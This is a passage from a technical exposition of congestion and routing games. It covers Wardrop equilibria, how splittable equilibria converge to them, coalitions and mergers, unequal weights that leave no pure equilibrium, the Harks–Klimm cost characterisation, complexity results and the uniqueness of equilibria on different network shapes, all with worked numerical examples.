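The difference shrinks as the players become smaller. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, consider n players of equal weight who each choose between two identical links by tossing a fair coin. If the weights add up to 1, the load on a link has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). If the cost per unit of weight on a link equals its load, the expected total cost is 1/2 + 1/(2n), which falls from 1 for a single player to 0.505 for a hundred.

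### A crowd of negligible users

Jacquot and Wan represent a continuum of users as the points of the interval from 0 to 1. A single point has no length, so each user has no weight, and the load on a link is an integral over all users.

The traffic researcher John Wardrop described the equilibrium of many small users in 1952. In a *Wardrop equilibrium*, all routes in use between the same two places have the same unit cost, and no unused route has a lower one. A large player equalises marginal costs instead. For a negligible user, marginal and unit costs are the same.

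Wardrop equilibrium also has a simpler existence proof. Wan credits Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten with showing that one can find it by minimising

Σₑ ∫ cₑ(t) dt, where each integral runs from 0 to the load xₑ.

The derivative of this sum with respect to the load on e is the unit cost of e, so the first-order conditions for a minimum are Wardrop's conditions. The sum is convex whenever the unit costs are nondecreasing, even if the unit costs are not convex. The proof doesn't need a fixed-point theorem. If the unit costs are strictly increasing, the equilibrium loads are unique.

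The toll game has no pure equilibrium with its two large players, but it has a Wardrop equilibrium if a crowd of small users with the same total weight replaces each of them. The first crowd puts both its units on link a, where the unit cost is 1 rather than the 1.1 on its private link. The second crowd stays on its private link at 0.9. A large player in the first crowd's place would move most of her weight off link a to lower the unit cost of the rest, but a single small user stays because she cannot affect that cost.

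### From one player to many

The two-link example with unit costs x on link a and x + 1 on link b shows what happens between these extremes. Keep the total weight at 3 and divide it among n equal players. Let A be the load on link a. Each player has A/n there and (3 − A)/n on link b, so her marginal costs are equal when

A + A/n = (4 − A) + (3 − A)/n.

Solving for A gives

A = (4n + 3)/(2(n + 1)).

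The total cost is A² + (3 − A)(4 − A).

| Number of players | Load and unit cost on link a | Unit cost on link b | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.750 | 2.250 | 5.875 |
| 2 | 1.833 | 2.167 | 5.889 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 2.125 | 5.906 |
| 10 | 1.955 | 2.045 | 5.959 |
| 100 | 1.995 | 2.005 | 5.995 |
| Crowd | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A single player bears the whole cost, so her choice is the social optimum. The difference between the unit costs is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as the number of players n rises.

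At the Wardrop equilibrium, a user who moves from link a to link b is no better or worse off. But her move relieves the two units of traffic on link a and burdens only the one unit on link b, so it saves the others a net 1 per unit of traffic moved. She ignores that saving because it goes to other people. Each of n equal players owns 1/n of the traffic on each link and so counts 1/n of the saving, while a single player who controls all the traffic counts all of it.

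The players' weights don't have to be equal. With weights 1 and 2, the load on link a was also 11/6, or about 1.833. On parallel links, if every player uses every link in use, adding up the players' equilibrium conditions gives an equation that involves only the total loads and the number of players.

For equal players with a common origin and destination, Cominetti and colleagues show that the pattern in the table holds on any network with convex, increasing costs. Let F be the total cost and G the sum of integrals that a crowd minimises. The potential function for n equal players, multiplied by n, is F + (n − 1)G. Let x be the loads that minimise it for n players and y the loads that minimise it for a smaller number m. Then

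F(x) + (n − 1)G(x) ≤ F(y) + (n − 1)G(y),

F(y) + (m − 1)G(y) ≤ F(x) + (m − 1)G(x).

Adding the two inequalities gives G(x) ≤ G(y), and the second then gives F(y) ≤ F(x). The total cost with fewer equal players is therefore never higher than with more, and the cost of the Wardrop equilibrium is an upper limit. The number of players makes no difference if every unit cost is a constant times the same power of the load and all players share an origin and a destination, because the equilibrium loads are then optimal for any number of players.

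### A weight as a coalition

The same three units of traffic could belong to one player, ten players or many small users. A player's weight is the amount of traffic that one decision-maker controls, and the decision-maker takes into account the congestion that each part of this traffic causes the rest. In Wan's model, coalitions of small users are players in this sense and share parallel links with independent users.

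Suppose that users with a combined weight of 2.5 form a coalition on the two links, while users with the remaining weight of 0.5 choose independently. In equilibrium, the independent users all take link a, and the coalition puts 1.375 units on link a and 1.125 on link b. The cost per unit is then 1.875 on link a and 2.125 on link b, so the independent users have a unit cost of 1.875 and the coalition averages 1.9875. Without the coalition, every user's unit cost would be 2. The coalition therefore lowers the average cost for both groups, but the reduction per unit is ten times as large for the independent users as for coalition members.

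Wan proves that this holds more generally on parallel links with convex, strictly increasing costs. Forming coalitions never raises the average cost of any coalition or the cost of the independent users. A larger coalition's average cost is at least as high as a smaller one's, and an independent user's cost is never higher than a coalition's average. This gives members a reason to leave, and if some do, congestion does not ease for the users outside.

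A coalition can also be too small to have any effect. If its weight is 2 or less in this example, any traffic it moves from link a to link b prompts independent users to move the other way, until both unit costs are 2 again.

The members on link b have a cost of 2.125, which is higher than it would be without the coalition. Klimm and Warode expect navigation services and ride-sharing platforms to make some of their traffic worse off in this way for the sake of the rest. Cominetti and colleagues suggest that such a service could assign its users to routes at random, so that nobody always gets the slow one. In the example, each member would then have a 55% chance of taking link a. Unlike independent coin tosses, this keeps the loads certain, because the service still sends exactly 55% of its traffic on link a.

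### Convergence to the crowd

In *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*, Haurie and Marcotte proved the first general result about the limit of many players. They replaced each player with n identical smaller ones with the same origin and destination, and showed that the total traffic on each link approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as n grows. Demand in their model depends on cost, but the same reasoning applies to fixed weights. The variational inequalities for the Nash and Wardrop equilibria differ only in the terms xᵢₑ · cₑ′(xₑ), which vanish as the players shrink.

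Jacquot and Wan turned this reasoning into an explicit bound for unequal players on parallel links. The main steps are short when every player may use every link. Let xₑ be the loads at a splittable equilibrium and zₑ those at the Wardrop equilibrium, and assign player i a share zᵢₑ of the Wardrop loads in proportion to her weight. Adding the two variational inequalities gives

Σₑ (cₑ(xₑ) − cₑ(zₑ)) · (xₑ − zₑ) ≤ Σᵢ Σₑ xᵢₑ · cₑ′(xₑ) · (zᵢₑ − xᵢₑ).

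If every slope lies between two positive numbers k and K, the left side is at least k times the squared distance between the two load vectors. The right side is at most K times the sum of the squared weights, which is no more than K times the total weight times the largest weight. So

(distance)² ≤ (K/k) · (total weight) · (largest weight).

For n equal players with a total weight of 3 on the two links above, this means the distance is at most 3/√n. The true distance is 1/(√2 · (n + 1)), which shrinks much faster than the bound guarantees. With 100 players, the bound is 0.3 and the distance is 0.007.

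The largest weight has to shrink, because adding players isn't enough if one of them keeps a large part of the traffic. Wan shows that if some coalitions keep their size while the others shrink to nothing, the equilibria approach the equilibrium of a game between the fixed coalitions and a crowd of negligibly small players. With a fixed coalition of weight 2.5 in the two-link example, the load on link a tends to 1.875 instead of 2.

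When players cannot split their weights, the random loads in their mixed equilibria also approach Wardrop loads, which are not random, as all weights shrink to zero and their total converges. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues prove this for any sequence of mixed equilibria, even if the players have different weights and different routes and the finite games have no pure equilibria.

The randomness doesn't disappear in every large game. The same researchers study players who each keep a weight of 1 but take part only with a small probability, like drivers who might be on the road in a given minute. As the number of potential players grows and these probabilities shrink, the loads approach Poisson random variables, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The researchers also plot traffic counts from a Dublin road on Thursday mornings in 2017 and 2018. These counts vary from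 week to week roughly as a Poisson distribution predicts, whereas Wardrop equilibrium gives only a single number for the load.

### When merging players raises the total cost

A merger does not always lower the total cost, even though equal players have a lower total cost when there are fewer of them. Cominetti and colleagues give a counterexample with two groups of small users, each group with a total weight of 1. Both groups can use a shared link with unit cost x. The first group also has a private link at a constant cost of 1.9 per unit, and the second has one at 2.8.

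In the Wardrop equilibrium, the second group puts its whole unit on the shared link and the first group adds 0.9. The cost per unit there is 1.9, so each group's cost is 1.9 and the total is 3.8. If the second group merges into one player, she moves 0.1 units to her private link to lower the cost of her other 0.9. But users from the first group replace those 0.1 units, so the shared link still costs 1.9 per unit. Her cost rises to 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.99, and the total rises to 3.89.

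She would be better off at the Wardrop equilibrium, but she cannot get back to it by moving alone. With the whole first group on the shared link, returning her 0.1 units would raise both the link's unit cost and her own cost to 2. She would gain from returning only if some of the first group left again, but in a Nash equilibrium she takes their choices as fixed.

The two groups in this example have different routes available. *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, 2010) shows that grouping a crowd into large players never raises the total cost above that of the Wardrop equilibrium when all traffic has the same origin and destination, the unit costs are convex and nondecreasing, and the network is *series-parallel*. A series-parallel network is one that can be built from single links by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

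Mergers between players who are already large need stronger conditions. Huang proves in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* that such mergers never raise the total cost if all players share an origin and a destination, the unit costs are affine, and the network is "well-designed". In a well-designed network, the socially optimal load on each link never falls as the total weight rises. Series-parallel networks with convex costs have this property.

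Huang shows by example that neither the network condition nor the cost condition can be dropped. The first example has affine costs on a network shaped like the haulier's, with a road from A to B. As the total weight rises from about 1.08 to 1.97, the optimal load on that road falls, so the network isn't well-designed. One player has weight 2.4 and six others have 0.1 each. When the six form two groups of three, the total cost rises from 75.092 to 75.118.

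The second example has only three parallel links, but their unit costs are 20x + 5000, x² + 500 and x¹¹. The players have weights 200, 20.9 and 0.1. When the two smaller ones merge, the total cost rises from 1,558,627 to 1,558,633. The smallest player had put everything on the third link, where the cost rises steeply with traffic. The merged player takes into account the effect of congestion on this traffic too, and moves about 0.06 units off the link. The largest player then moves about 0.05 units onto it, partly from the first link. The first and third links end up with less traffic and the second with more. The shift from the first link to the second raises the total cost by more than the lighter traffic on the third link reduces it.

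Both increases are tiny, about 0.03% and 0.0004%, but the effect on individual players can be larger. In the second example, the merging players' combined cost rises by about 219, or 0.2%, while the cost of the largest player, who took no part in the merger, falls by about 212.

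## Why indivisible weights can leave no equilibrium

When players cannot split their weights, a game may have no pure equilibrium even if unit costs are convex and increasing. There is a counterexample with two players on a network of six roads.

### What Kakutani's theorem still gives

An unsplittable player's pure strategies are isolated points, so Kakutani's theorem applies only if she may also choose lotteries over them. The theorem then guarantees a mixed equilibrium, as in any finite game, whatever the unit costs. A pure equilibrium is a fixed point at which every player chooses a single strategy with certainty, and the theorem does not guarantee a fixed point of this kind.

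Proving that pure equilibria exist in unsplittable games therefore requires another kind of argument. In *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) remark that the potential function Rosenthal introduced in 1973 is still essentially the only general tool.

### Rosenthal's potential

In Rosenthal's games every player has a weight of one, so the load on resource e is the number nₑ of players using it. His potential is

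Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ)].

Suppose one player moves from the set S to the set T. On each resource that she joins, Φ gains the term cₑ(nₑ + 1), which is what she now pays there. On each resource that she leaves, Φ loses the term cₑ(nₑ), which is what she paid before. So

change in Φ = Σ cₑ(nₑ + 1) over T∖S − Σ cₑ(nₑ) over S∖T = change in her cost.

There are finitely many profiles, so Φ has a minimum, and at that minimum no player can lower her cost by moving alone. For the same reason, players who improve one at a time must eventually stop. Neither result requires the unit costs to be convex or even increasing.

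To see what goes wrong with unequal weights, imagine placing the players on the resources one at a time and recording each player's cost at the load when she arrives. Φ is the sum of these recorded costs. Only the last player's recorded cost is her actual cost, but when all weights are equal, the sum is the same in every order, so we can treat any player as the last.

With unequal weights, the natural counterpart charges each arriving player her weight times the current unit cost. On a road with unit cost 3x² and two players of weights 1 and 2, the charges total 1 × 3 + 2 × 27 = 57 if the light player arrives first and 2 × 12 + 1 × 27 = 51 if the heavy player does. Because the total depends on the order of arrival, no single sum tracks both players' costs.

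For an affine unit cost αx + β, both orders give the same sum, α(w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂²) + β(w₁ + w₂). Weighted games with affine costs therefore have an exact potential and a pure equilibrium, a result that Harks and Klimm credit to Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis.

### A network without an equilibrium

Six one-way roads connect an origin s, a destination t and two junctions v and w.

| Road | Unit cost at load x |
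|---|---|
| s to t | 47x |
| s to v | 3x² |
| v to t | x² + 44 |
| v to w | 6x² |
| s to w | x + 33 |
| w to t | 13x |

Four routes lead from s to t: P1 is the direct road, P2 goes through v, P3 through w, and P4 through v and then w. A light player with weight 1 and a heavy player with weight 2 each choose one route. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) presents this game as an example with no pure equilibrium, and *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) uses it for the same purpose.

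The table gives the cost per unit of weight in all sixteen profiles, with the light player's cost first.

| Light player's route | Heavy on P1 | Heavy on P2 | Heavy on P3 | Heavy on P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 141, 141 | 47, 60 | 47, 61 | 47, 62 |
| P2 | 48, 94 | 80, 80 | 48, 61 | 72, 77 |
| P3 | 47, 94 | 47, 60 | 75, 75 | 73, 75 |
| P4 | 22, 94 | 46, 75 | 48, 74 | 120, 120 |

If the light player is on P1, the heavy player's best route is P2, at 60 compared with 61 on P3. The light player then prefers P4, at 46 compared with 47 on P1. Once the light player is on P4, the heavy player prefers P3, at 74 compared with 75 on P2. The light player then returns to P1, at 47 compared with 48 on P4, and the cycle repeats.

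No profile outside the cycle is stable either. The light player's only best reply is P4 when the heavy player is on P1 or P2, and P1 when the heavy player is on P3 or P4, so in an equilibrium she would be on P1 or P4. The heavy player's best reply is P2 if she is on P1 and P3 if she is on P4, and in both cases she then does better by switching paths.

The two players disagree about which road to share. When the light player is on P4 and the heavy player is on P2, they share the road from s to v. If the heavy player is on P3 instead, they share the road from w to t. Sharing the road from s to v raises the light player's unit cost by 27 − 3 = 24 and the heavy player's by 27 − 12 = 15. On the road from w to t, the increases are 39 − 13 = 26 and 39 − 26 = 13. So the light player would rather share the first road, and the heavy player the second. The remaining costs are close enough for these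 small differences to decide every move.

The same road is the reason the game has no exact potential. Over one full cycle, the movers' private costs change by −2, −1, −2 and −1, because the heavy player saves 1 on each of her two units. An exact potential would change by the same amounts and so fall by 6, but it has to return to its starting value when the cycle does. The 6 comes from the road with unit cost 3x², where the players' costs on arrival add up to 51 if the heavy player arrives first and 57 if she arrives second. In the cycle she enters that road first and also leaves it first, and the changes on all other roads cancel out. Even a weaker potential, which only has to fall whenever a player improves, is impossible, because it would have to be lower at the end of the cycle than at the start, although the two states are the same.

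If both players have weight 1, the same network has an equilibrium. When both are on P4, each has a cost of 62 and Φ is 84. If one moves to P1, her cost falls by 15, to 47, and Φ also falls by 15, to 69. Neither player can then lower her cost by moving.

### Lotteries and endless cycles

The game with weights 1 and 2 has a mixed equilibrium in which the light player chooses P1 or P4 with equal probability, and the heavy player chooses P2 or P3 with equal probability. The light player's expected cost is 47 on either of her routes, and the heavy player's is 67.5 per unit, or 135 in total. This equilibrium is unique because repeatedly eliminating strategies that always cost more than some alternative leaves only these four routes, and the remaining game has the structure of matching pennies.

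Goemans and his coauthors doubt that players in many such games would randomise, and study what happens if they keep reacting to each other instead. They define a *sink equilibrium* as a set of profiles in which best replies can lead from any profile to any other but never out of the set. Every finite game has one, and here it consists of the four profiles in the cycle. If a randomly chosen player makes a best reply at each step, all four profiles occur equally often in the long run, and the players' total cost averages 182. The mixed equilibrium has the same frequencies and average cost. The predictions still differ from day to day, because each profile in the cycle determines which one comes next, whereas the mixed equilibrium draws each day's profile independently.

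### The same weights, divided

If both players can split their weights, the game has a pure equilibrium by the existence theorem for splittable weights, because all six unit costs are convex and increasing. The equilibrium is approximately as follows.

| Route | Light player's amount | Heavy player's amount | Light player's marginal cost | Heavy player's marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
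| P2 | 0 | 0.60 | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| P3 | 0 | 0.41 | 61.3 | 65.1 |
| P4 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 58.9 | 65.1 |

As a check on one entry, the direct road carries about 0.879 units, of which 0.506 belong to the heavy player, so her marginal cost there is 47 × (0.879 + 0.506) ≈ 65.1. She uses all four routes, at equal marginal cost. The light player uses P1 and P4 at equal marginal cost, and her marginal costs on the other two routes are higher. Both players therefore meet the conditions for an equilibrium.

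The unsplittable players jump between routes over a difference of 1, while the splittable players shift weight until the difference is gone. The splittable players' costs are also much lower, at about 37.9 instead of an expected 47 for the light player and about 92 instead of 135 for the heavy player, mainly because neither has to put all her traffic on the same steep roads.

### Which unit costs guarantee an equilibrium

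The six-road network mixes linear and quadratic costs. For two players, one can measure the conflict on a resource by dividing the rise in the heavy player's unit cost when the light player joins her by the rise in the light player's unit cost when the heavy player joins. This ratio is 15/24 = 5/8 on the road from s to v and 13/26 = 1/2 on the road from w to t. If the ratio were the same on every resource, multiplying each player's costs by a suitable constant would make the order of arrival irrelevant. The rescaled game would then have a potential, and therefore an equilibrium. The original game would have the same equilibrium, because rescaling does not change anyone's best replies.

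Harks and Klimm determined exactly which continuous unit costs guarantee a pure equilibrium, whatever the players' weights and allowable sets. For games with two players, every unit cost must be monotone, and any two non-constant costs must be related by c₁ = a · c₂ + b for some constants a and b. Such costs give the same ratio.

With three players the requirement is stricter, because a third player may already be using some of the resources, and her load can change the ratio. Harks and Klimm prove that only two families of costs then guarantee an equilibrium:

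- all unit costs are affine, αx + β;
- all unit costs are exponential, a · exp(φx) + b, with the same exponent φ on every resource.

The constants other than φ may differ between resources.

In the exponential case, each resource e has unit cost aₑ · exp(φxₑ) + bₑ at load xₑ, with the same φ for every resource. When a player of weight w joins e and brings its load to xₑ, the quantity aₑ · exp(φxₑ) rises by k · aₑ · exp(φxₑ), where the factor k = 1 − exp(−φw) depends only on her weight. Let Φ be the sum of aₑ · exp(φxₑ) over all resources, plus bₑ times the sum of the factors k of the players on each resource e. Whenever a player moves, Φ changes by her k times the change in her unit cost. If φ is positive, so is k, and Φ falls exactly when the move lowers her unit cost. If two resources had different exponents, a player's k would differ between them, and the argument would fail.

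For the converse, Harks and Klimm show how to build a game without an equilibrium from any kind of cost that is neither affine nor exponential. They require that shifting a cost function by any fixed load give the same function, up to multiplying by a constant and adding a constant. Among continuous functions, only affine and exponential ones meet this condition.

They illustrate the construction with six resources that all have the unit cost x³.

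| Player | Weight | Allowable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6} |
| Player 2 | 2 | {1, 2, 4} or {3, 5, 6} |
| Player 3 | 1 | {3, 4} only |

Players 1 and 2 always share either two resources that player 3 does not use or one that she does. Sharing the two resources raises player 1's cost by 2 × (27 − 1) = 52 and player 2's unit cost by 2 × (27 − 8) = 38. Sharing the one that player 3 uses raises these costs by 64 − 8 = 56 and 64 − 27 = 37, respectively. Player 1 therefore prefers to share the two resources, player 2 prefers to share the one, and either can switch between these arrangements by moving alone. So there is no pure equilibrium, even though all resources have the same convex, increasing cost.

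If players 1 and 2 can split their weights, there is an equilibrium in which each puts half her weight on each of her two sets. By symmetry, each player's two sets then have equal marginal costs. The cost per unit of weight is 22.4 for both players, compared with at least 62 for player 1 and 80 for player 2 in the unsplittable game.

The characterisation also holds for directed road networks with positive costs if players can have different origins and destinations. For undirected networks, Harks and Klimm prove it for four or more players. They left open the case in which everyone travels between the same two places.

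Part of this difficulty disappears when there are many users, each with negligible weight. For two very small weights, the ratio is close to the ratio of the weights, whatever the cost function. In line with this, *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) finds that if users contribute different positive amounts to a single measure of congestion, multiplying each user's costs by that user's contribution always produces a potential game. This can fail if there are several measures and users contribute to them in different proportions, as lorries and cars might to traffic and road wear.

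### Roads and queues

Engineers use road formulas of degree 4 and queueing delays, which belong to neither family. For both of these delay functions, Harks and Klimm's theorem yields three-player games in which every resource has the same cost function and no pure equilibrium exists. The table shows which increasing costs guarantee an equilibrium. It omits the condition that links with a capacity must have room for the traffic.

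| Unit costs | Splittable weights | Two unsplittable players | Three or more unsplittable players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential with a common exponent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant plus a multiple of x⁴ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Queueing delay, equal capacities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Queueing delay, different capacities | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows differ because changing the capacity changes the shape of the delay curve. For players with weights 1 and 2, the ratio is 9/16 on a link with capacity 10 and 2/3 on one with capacity 5.

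"No" means that some games with these costs have no pure equilibrium, though others may have one. A network designer who doesn't know the weights or routes in advance cannot rule out the games without one. Harks and Klimm suggest that such games may help explain unstable traffic in telecommunication and road networks. Their theorem shows that instability is possible, but not how often real weights and routes produce it.

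### How unstable the games can be

In the six-road network, the players keep switching routes for tiny savings. When the light player is on P4 and the heavy player is on P2, only the heavy player can gain by switching, and she saves just 1 in 75. A switching penalty slightly larger than that saving would keep both players in place.

Christodoulou and colleagues ask how large the savings can be. They call a profile an *α-approximate equilibrium* if no player can reduce her cost by more than a factor of α. In one game from the family they construct, a heavy player has weight 1 and a light player has, say, weight 0.3. Resources a and a′ have unit cost x, and resources b and b′ have unit cost 0.58x². The heavy player chooses {a, b} or {a′, b′}, and the light player chooses {a, b′} or {a′, b}, so they always share exactly one resource.

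If the heavy and light players share a resource with a quadratic cost, the heavy player's cost is 1.98 and would fall to 1.88 if it switched. If they share one with a linear cost, the light player's cost is 1.35 and would fall to 1.28 if it switched. In every profile, one of them can lower its cost by about 5%.

For polynomials of degree up to 4 with nonnegative coefficients, the same family contains two-player games in which some player can always reduce her cost by a factor of nearly 1.153, or about 13%. With higher degrees and many light players, the factor grows without limit, at least as fast as √d/(2 ln d) for large d. The factor cannot exceed d, however, because a d-approximate equilibrium always exists for polynomials of degree d. For arbitrary nondecreasing costs, every game with n players has an n-approximate equilibrium, so the factor cannot exceed 2 in a two-player game.

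### Allowable sets that guarantee an equilibrium

The structure of the allowable sets can also guarantee a pure equilibrium. On parallel links, where each unsplittable player chooses a single link, a pure equilibrium always exists if unit costs are nondecreasing.

The proof of this lists all players' unit costs from highest to lowest. Suppose a player lowers her unit cost by moving to another link. The unit costs of the players she leaves behind do not rise. Those of the players she joins may rise, but only to her new cost, which is below her old one. So fewer players have a unit cost at least as high as her old one, and no cost above it changes. The new list is therefore smaller than the old one at the first entry where they differ. Since the list can never return to an earlier state, the improvements must end, and they can only end at an equilibrium. This argument does not depend on the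 weights or the curvature of the costs.

The argument also works when the allowable sets are the bases of a matroid, such as the pairs of servers on which a company can keep two copies of each file. If a player has a better set, she can improve by exchanging a single resource for one with a lower cost. The list now has one entry for each player and each resource she uses, and each exchange shortens or lowers its upper part, just as a change of link does.

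*Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Ackermann, 2009) shows that the matroid property is the most general condition on the structure of the allowable sets that guarantees an equilibrium. If the sets lack this property, some choice of weights and nondecreasing costs leaves no equilibrium. The routes in the six-road network lack it because they contain different numbers of roads (one, two or three). The sets {a, b} and {a′, b′} are the same size but fail the exchange property because the heavy player cannot choose {a′, b}.

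According to *Pure Nash equilibria in player-specific and weighted congestion games* (2009), matroid structure also guarantees an equilibrium when players have equal weights but different unit costs on the same resource. The guarantee does not cover games with both unequal weights and different unit costs. Harks and Klimm credit Milchtaich with an example of such a game, with unsplittable weights, that has no pure equilibrium.

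On parallel links, letting players split their weights can even remove an equilibrium. In the earlier game with a unit cost that levels off, player 1 has weight 2 and player 2 has weight 1. If neither can split, the game has a pure equilibrium in which player 1 uses the shared link at a unit cost of 1 instead of her private link at 1.1, and player 2 uses her private link at 0.9 instead of the shared one. If both can split, the game has no pure equilibrium.

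### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Outside these special cases, weighted unsplittable games can be equivalent to any finite game, given a suitable network in which certain roads may be open only to certain players (Milchtaich 2015, *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*). Matching pennies, for example, can be written as a routing game. With equal weights, only games with an exact potential can be represented this way.

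One can test a small game by checking every profile, as in the table for the six-road network. With twenty players and four routes each, there are already 4²⁰, or about a trillion, profiles. Dunkel and Schulz (2006), in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games*, prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is strongly NP-complete for unsplittable weights, even if all players have the same origin and destination. This means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one, and that the difficulty remains when all numbers in the game are small. They obtain the same result for parallel links if each player has her own affine unit costs. With freely divisible weights, such a game always has an equilibrium when the costs are nondecreasing. (Dunkel and Schulz also prove hardness for a game they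 call splittable, but there players can divide their weights only into whole units.)

Their proofs allow the unit cost to be set separately at each load. Christodoulou and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete for polynomial costs by making players imitate a circuit. Each gate in the circuit outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Any circuit can be built from such gates.

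Each gate has two resources, labelled 0 and 1, and a player who must choose one of them. The two players who represent the gate's inputs also use these resources, each according to her own value. With quadratic costs, resource 1 has cost x² and resource 0 has cost 3x², up to a common factor. Every player has weight 1.

| Inputs | Gate player's cost on 0 | Gate player's cost on 1 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
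| Both 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Both 0 | 27 | 1 | 1 |

The gate player also uses resources belonging to the gates that receive her output, but the common factors make the costs of those resources too small to affect her choice. The players therefore compute the circuit's output correctly in every equilibrium.

This part of the game has equal weights and always has an equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues then attach a weighted game that has none, so that the combined game has an equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1. Deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-complete problem. The same construction shows that deciding whether an α-approximate equilibrium exists is NP-complete for any rational α below the factors given above, such as 1.153 for polynomials of degree 4.

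## How many equilibria there are

Splittable players with convex, nondecreasing unit costs always have a pure equilibrium, but they may have more than one. For example, if two parallel links both cost 1 per unit at every load, every way of dividing the weights is an equilibrium. If the costs are also strictly increasing, the equilibrium on parallel links is unique. Other networks can still have several equilibria, with different loads and different costs for the players, so computing one equilibrium does not guarantee that the traffic will reach it.

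### Parallel links have one equilibrium

Orda and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique for parallel links. They assume that a player's marginal cost on a link strictly increases with both the amount q she sends there and the link's total load. The marginal cost c + q · c′ meets this condition whenever c is convex and strictly increasing. Players may have different cost functions on the same link.

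Suppose there are two equilibria, an old one and a new one. In each of them, let λᵢ be player i's marginal cost on the links she uses, which is no higher than on the others. Two rules follow:

- If a link's load is at least as high in the new equilibrium and λᵢ is no higher, player i has no more on that link than before.
- If a link's load is no higher in the new equilibrium and λᵢ is at least as high, player i has no less on that link than before.

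The first rule is obvious if she has nothing on the link in the new equilibrium. Otherwise her new marginal cost there equals her new λᵢ. This is at most her old λᵢ, which is at most her old marginal cost there. Since the load has not fallen, her own amount cannot have risen. The second rule follows from the first by exchanging the two equilibria.

Suppose that some links carry more in the new equilibrium. A player whose λᵢ has risen puts at least as much weight as before on every link that is not busier. Since her total weight is fixed, she puts no more than before on the busier links taken together. A player whose λᵢ has not risen puts no more than before on each busier link. Summed over all players, the load on the busier links is therefore no more than before, a contradiction. The same argument with the equilibria swapped shows that no link carries less, so all loads are the same.

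It remains to show that each player divides her weight in the same way. If some λᵢ had fallen while the loads stayed the same, player i would have strictly less than before on every link she now uses, so her amounts would add up to less than her weight. No λᵢ can have risen, for the same reason, so both rules apply to every player and every link, and all the amounts are equal.

### A network with two equilibria

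On a general network, a player can reduce her traffic on some links without increasing it by the same total amount on others, because her routes can have different numbers of links. The step that compares the busier links with the rest therefore fails.

Orda and colleagues give an example with four junctions and a road between each pair. Two users each send 40 units from junction 1 to junction 4.

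| Road | First equilibrium: user 1, user 2 | Second equilibrium: user 1, user 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 22, 18 | 20, 23 |
| 1 to 3 | 10, 12 | 18, 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 8, 10 | 2, 12 |
| 2 to 3 | 14, 2 | 4, 13 |
| 2 to 4 | 8, 16 | 16, 10 |
| 3 to 4 | 24, 14 | 22, 18 |

The construction gives each user a marginal cost on each road that increases with both her amount and the load and takes a prescribed value in each equilibrium. User 1's marginal cost is 201 on all four of her routes in the first equilibrium and 200 in the second. User 2's is 120 in the first and 150 in the second.

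The users in this example have different costs, which are not simply the amount a user sends on a road times a unit cost. Orda and colleagues left open whether a network could have several equilibria if all users had the same unit cost on any given road. They did prove that the equilibrium is unique when all users have the same weight, origin, destination and costs.

### Network shapes that guarantee uniqueness

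Later work looked for further conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. Shimkin (2007), in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing*, divides them into conditions on the costs and conditions on the shape of the network.

Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, study players who share an origin and a destination but may have different costs. They keep the parallel-link proof's assumptions about marginal costs and allow traffic in both directions on every road, with separate costs for each direction. They prove that the equilibrium is unique for all such costs exactly when the network is *nearly parallel*. This class of networks comes from Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, who asked which networks guarantee uniqueness for large numbers of small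 users with different costs.

A nearly parallel network essentially consists of parallel links between two junctions A and B, with at most one link from the origin to each junction and at most one from each junction to the destination. Networks of this kind joined end to end are also nearly parallel. The haulier's network is nearly parallel because it has a single link between A and B. Adding a direct road from the port to the city gives the network shape used by Orda and colleagues, which is not nearly parallel.

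For any network outside the class, Richman and Shimkin construct costs that give several equilibria. One of their basic examples has a direct road from the origin to the destination and a junction with two roads in and two roads out. Player 1 has weight 6, and players 2 and 3 have weight 4 each. Each player can use the direct road or one particular route through the junction. Player 1's route shares its first road with player 2's route and its second road with player 3's.

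| | Player 1 on the direct road, players 2 and 3 through the junction | Players 2 and 3 on the direct road, player 1 through the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's marginal cost: direct, junction | 12, 16 | 140, 48 |
| Player 2's marginal cost: direct, junction | 36, 16 | 72, 138 |
| Player 3's marginal cost: direct, junction | 36, 16 | 72, 138 |

In both columns, each player puts her whole weight on the route with the lower marginal cost, so both profiles are equilibria. Some unit costs rise exponentially once the load passes a threshold, which is why the marginal costs in the second column are so high.

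In *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues answered the question Orda and colleagues had left open. They found the first networks that have several equilibria even though all players have the same unit cost on each road. They also determined which network shapes guarantee uniqueness in that case. These shapes depend on the number of player *types*, where players of one type have the same weight, origin and destination.

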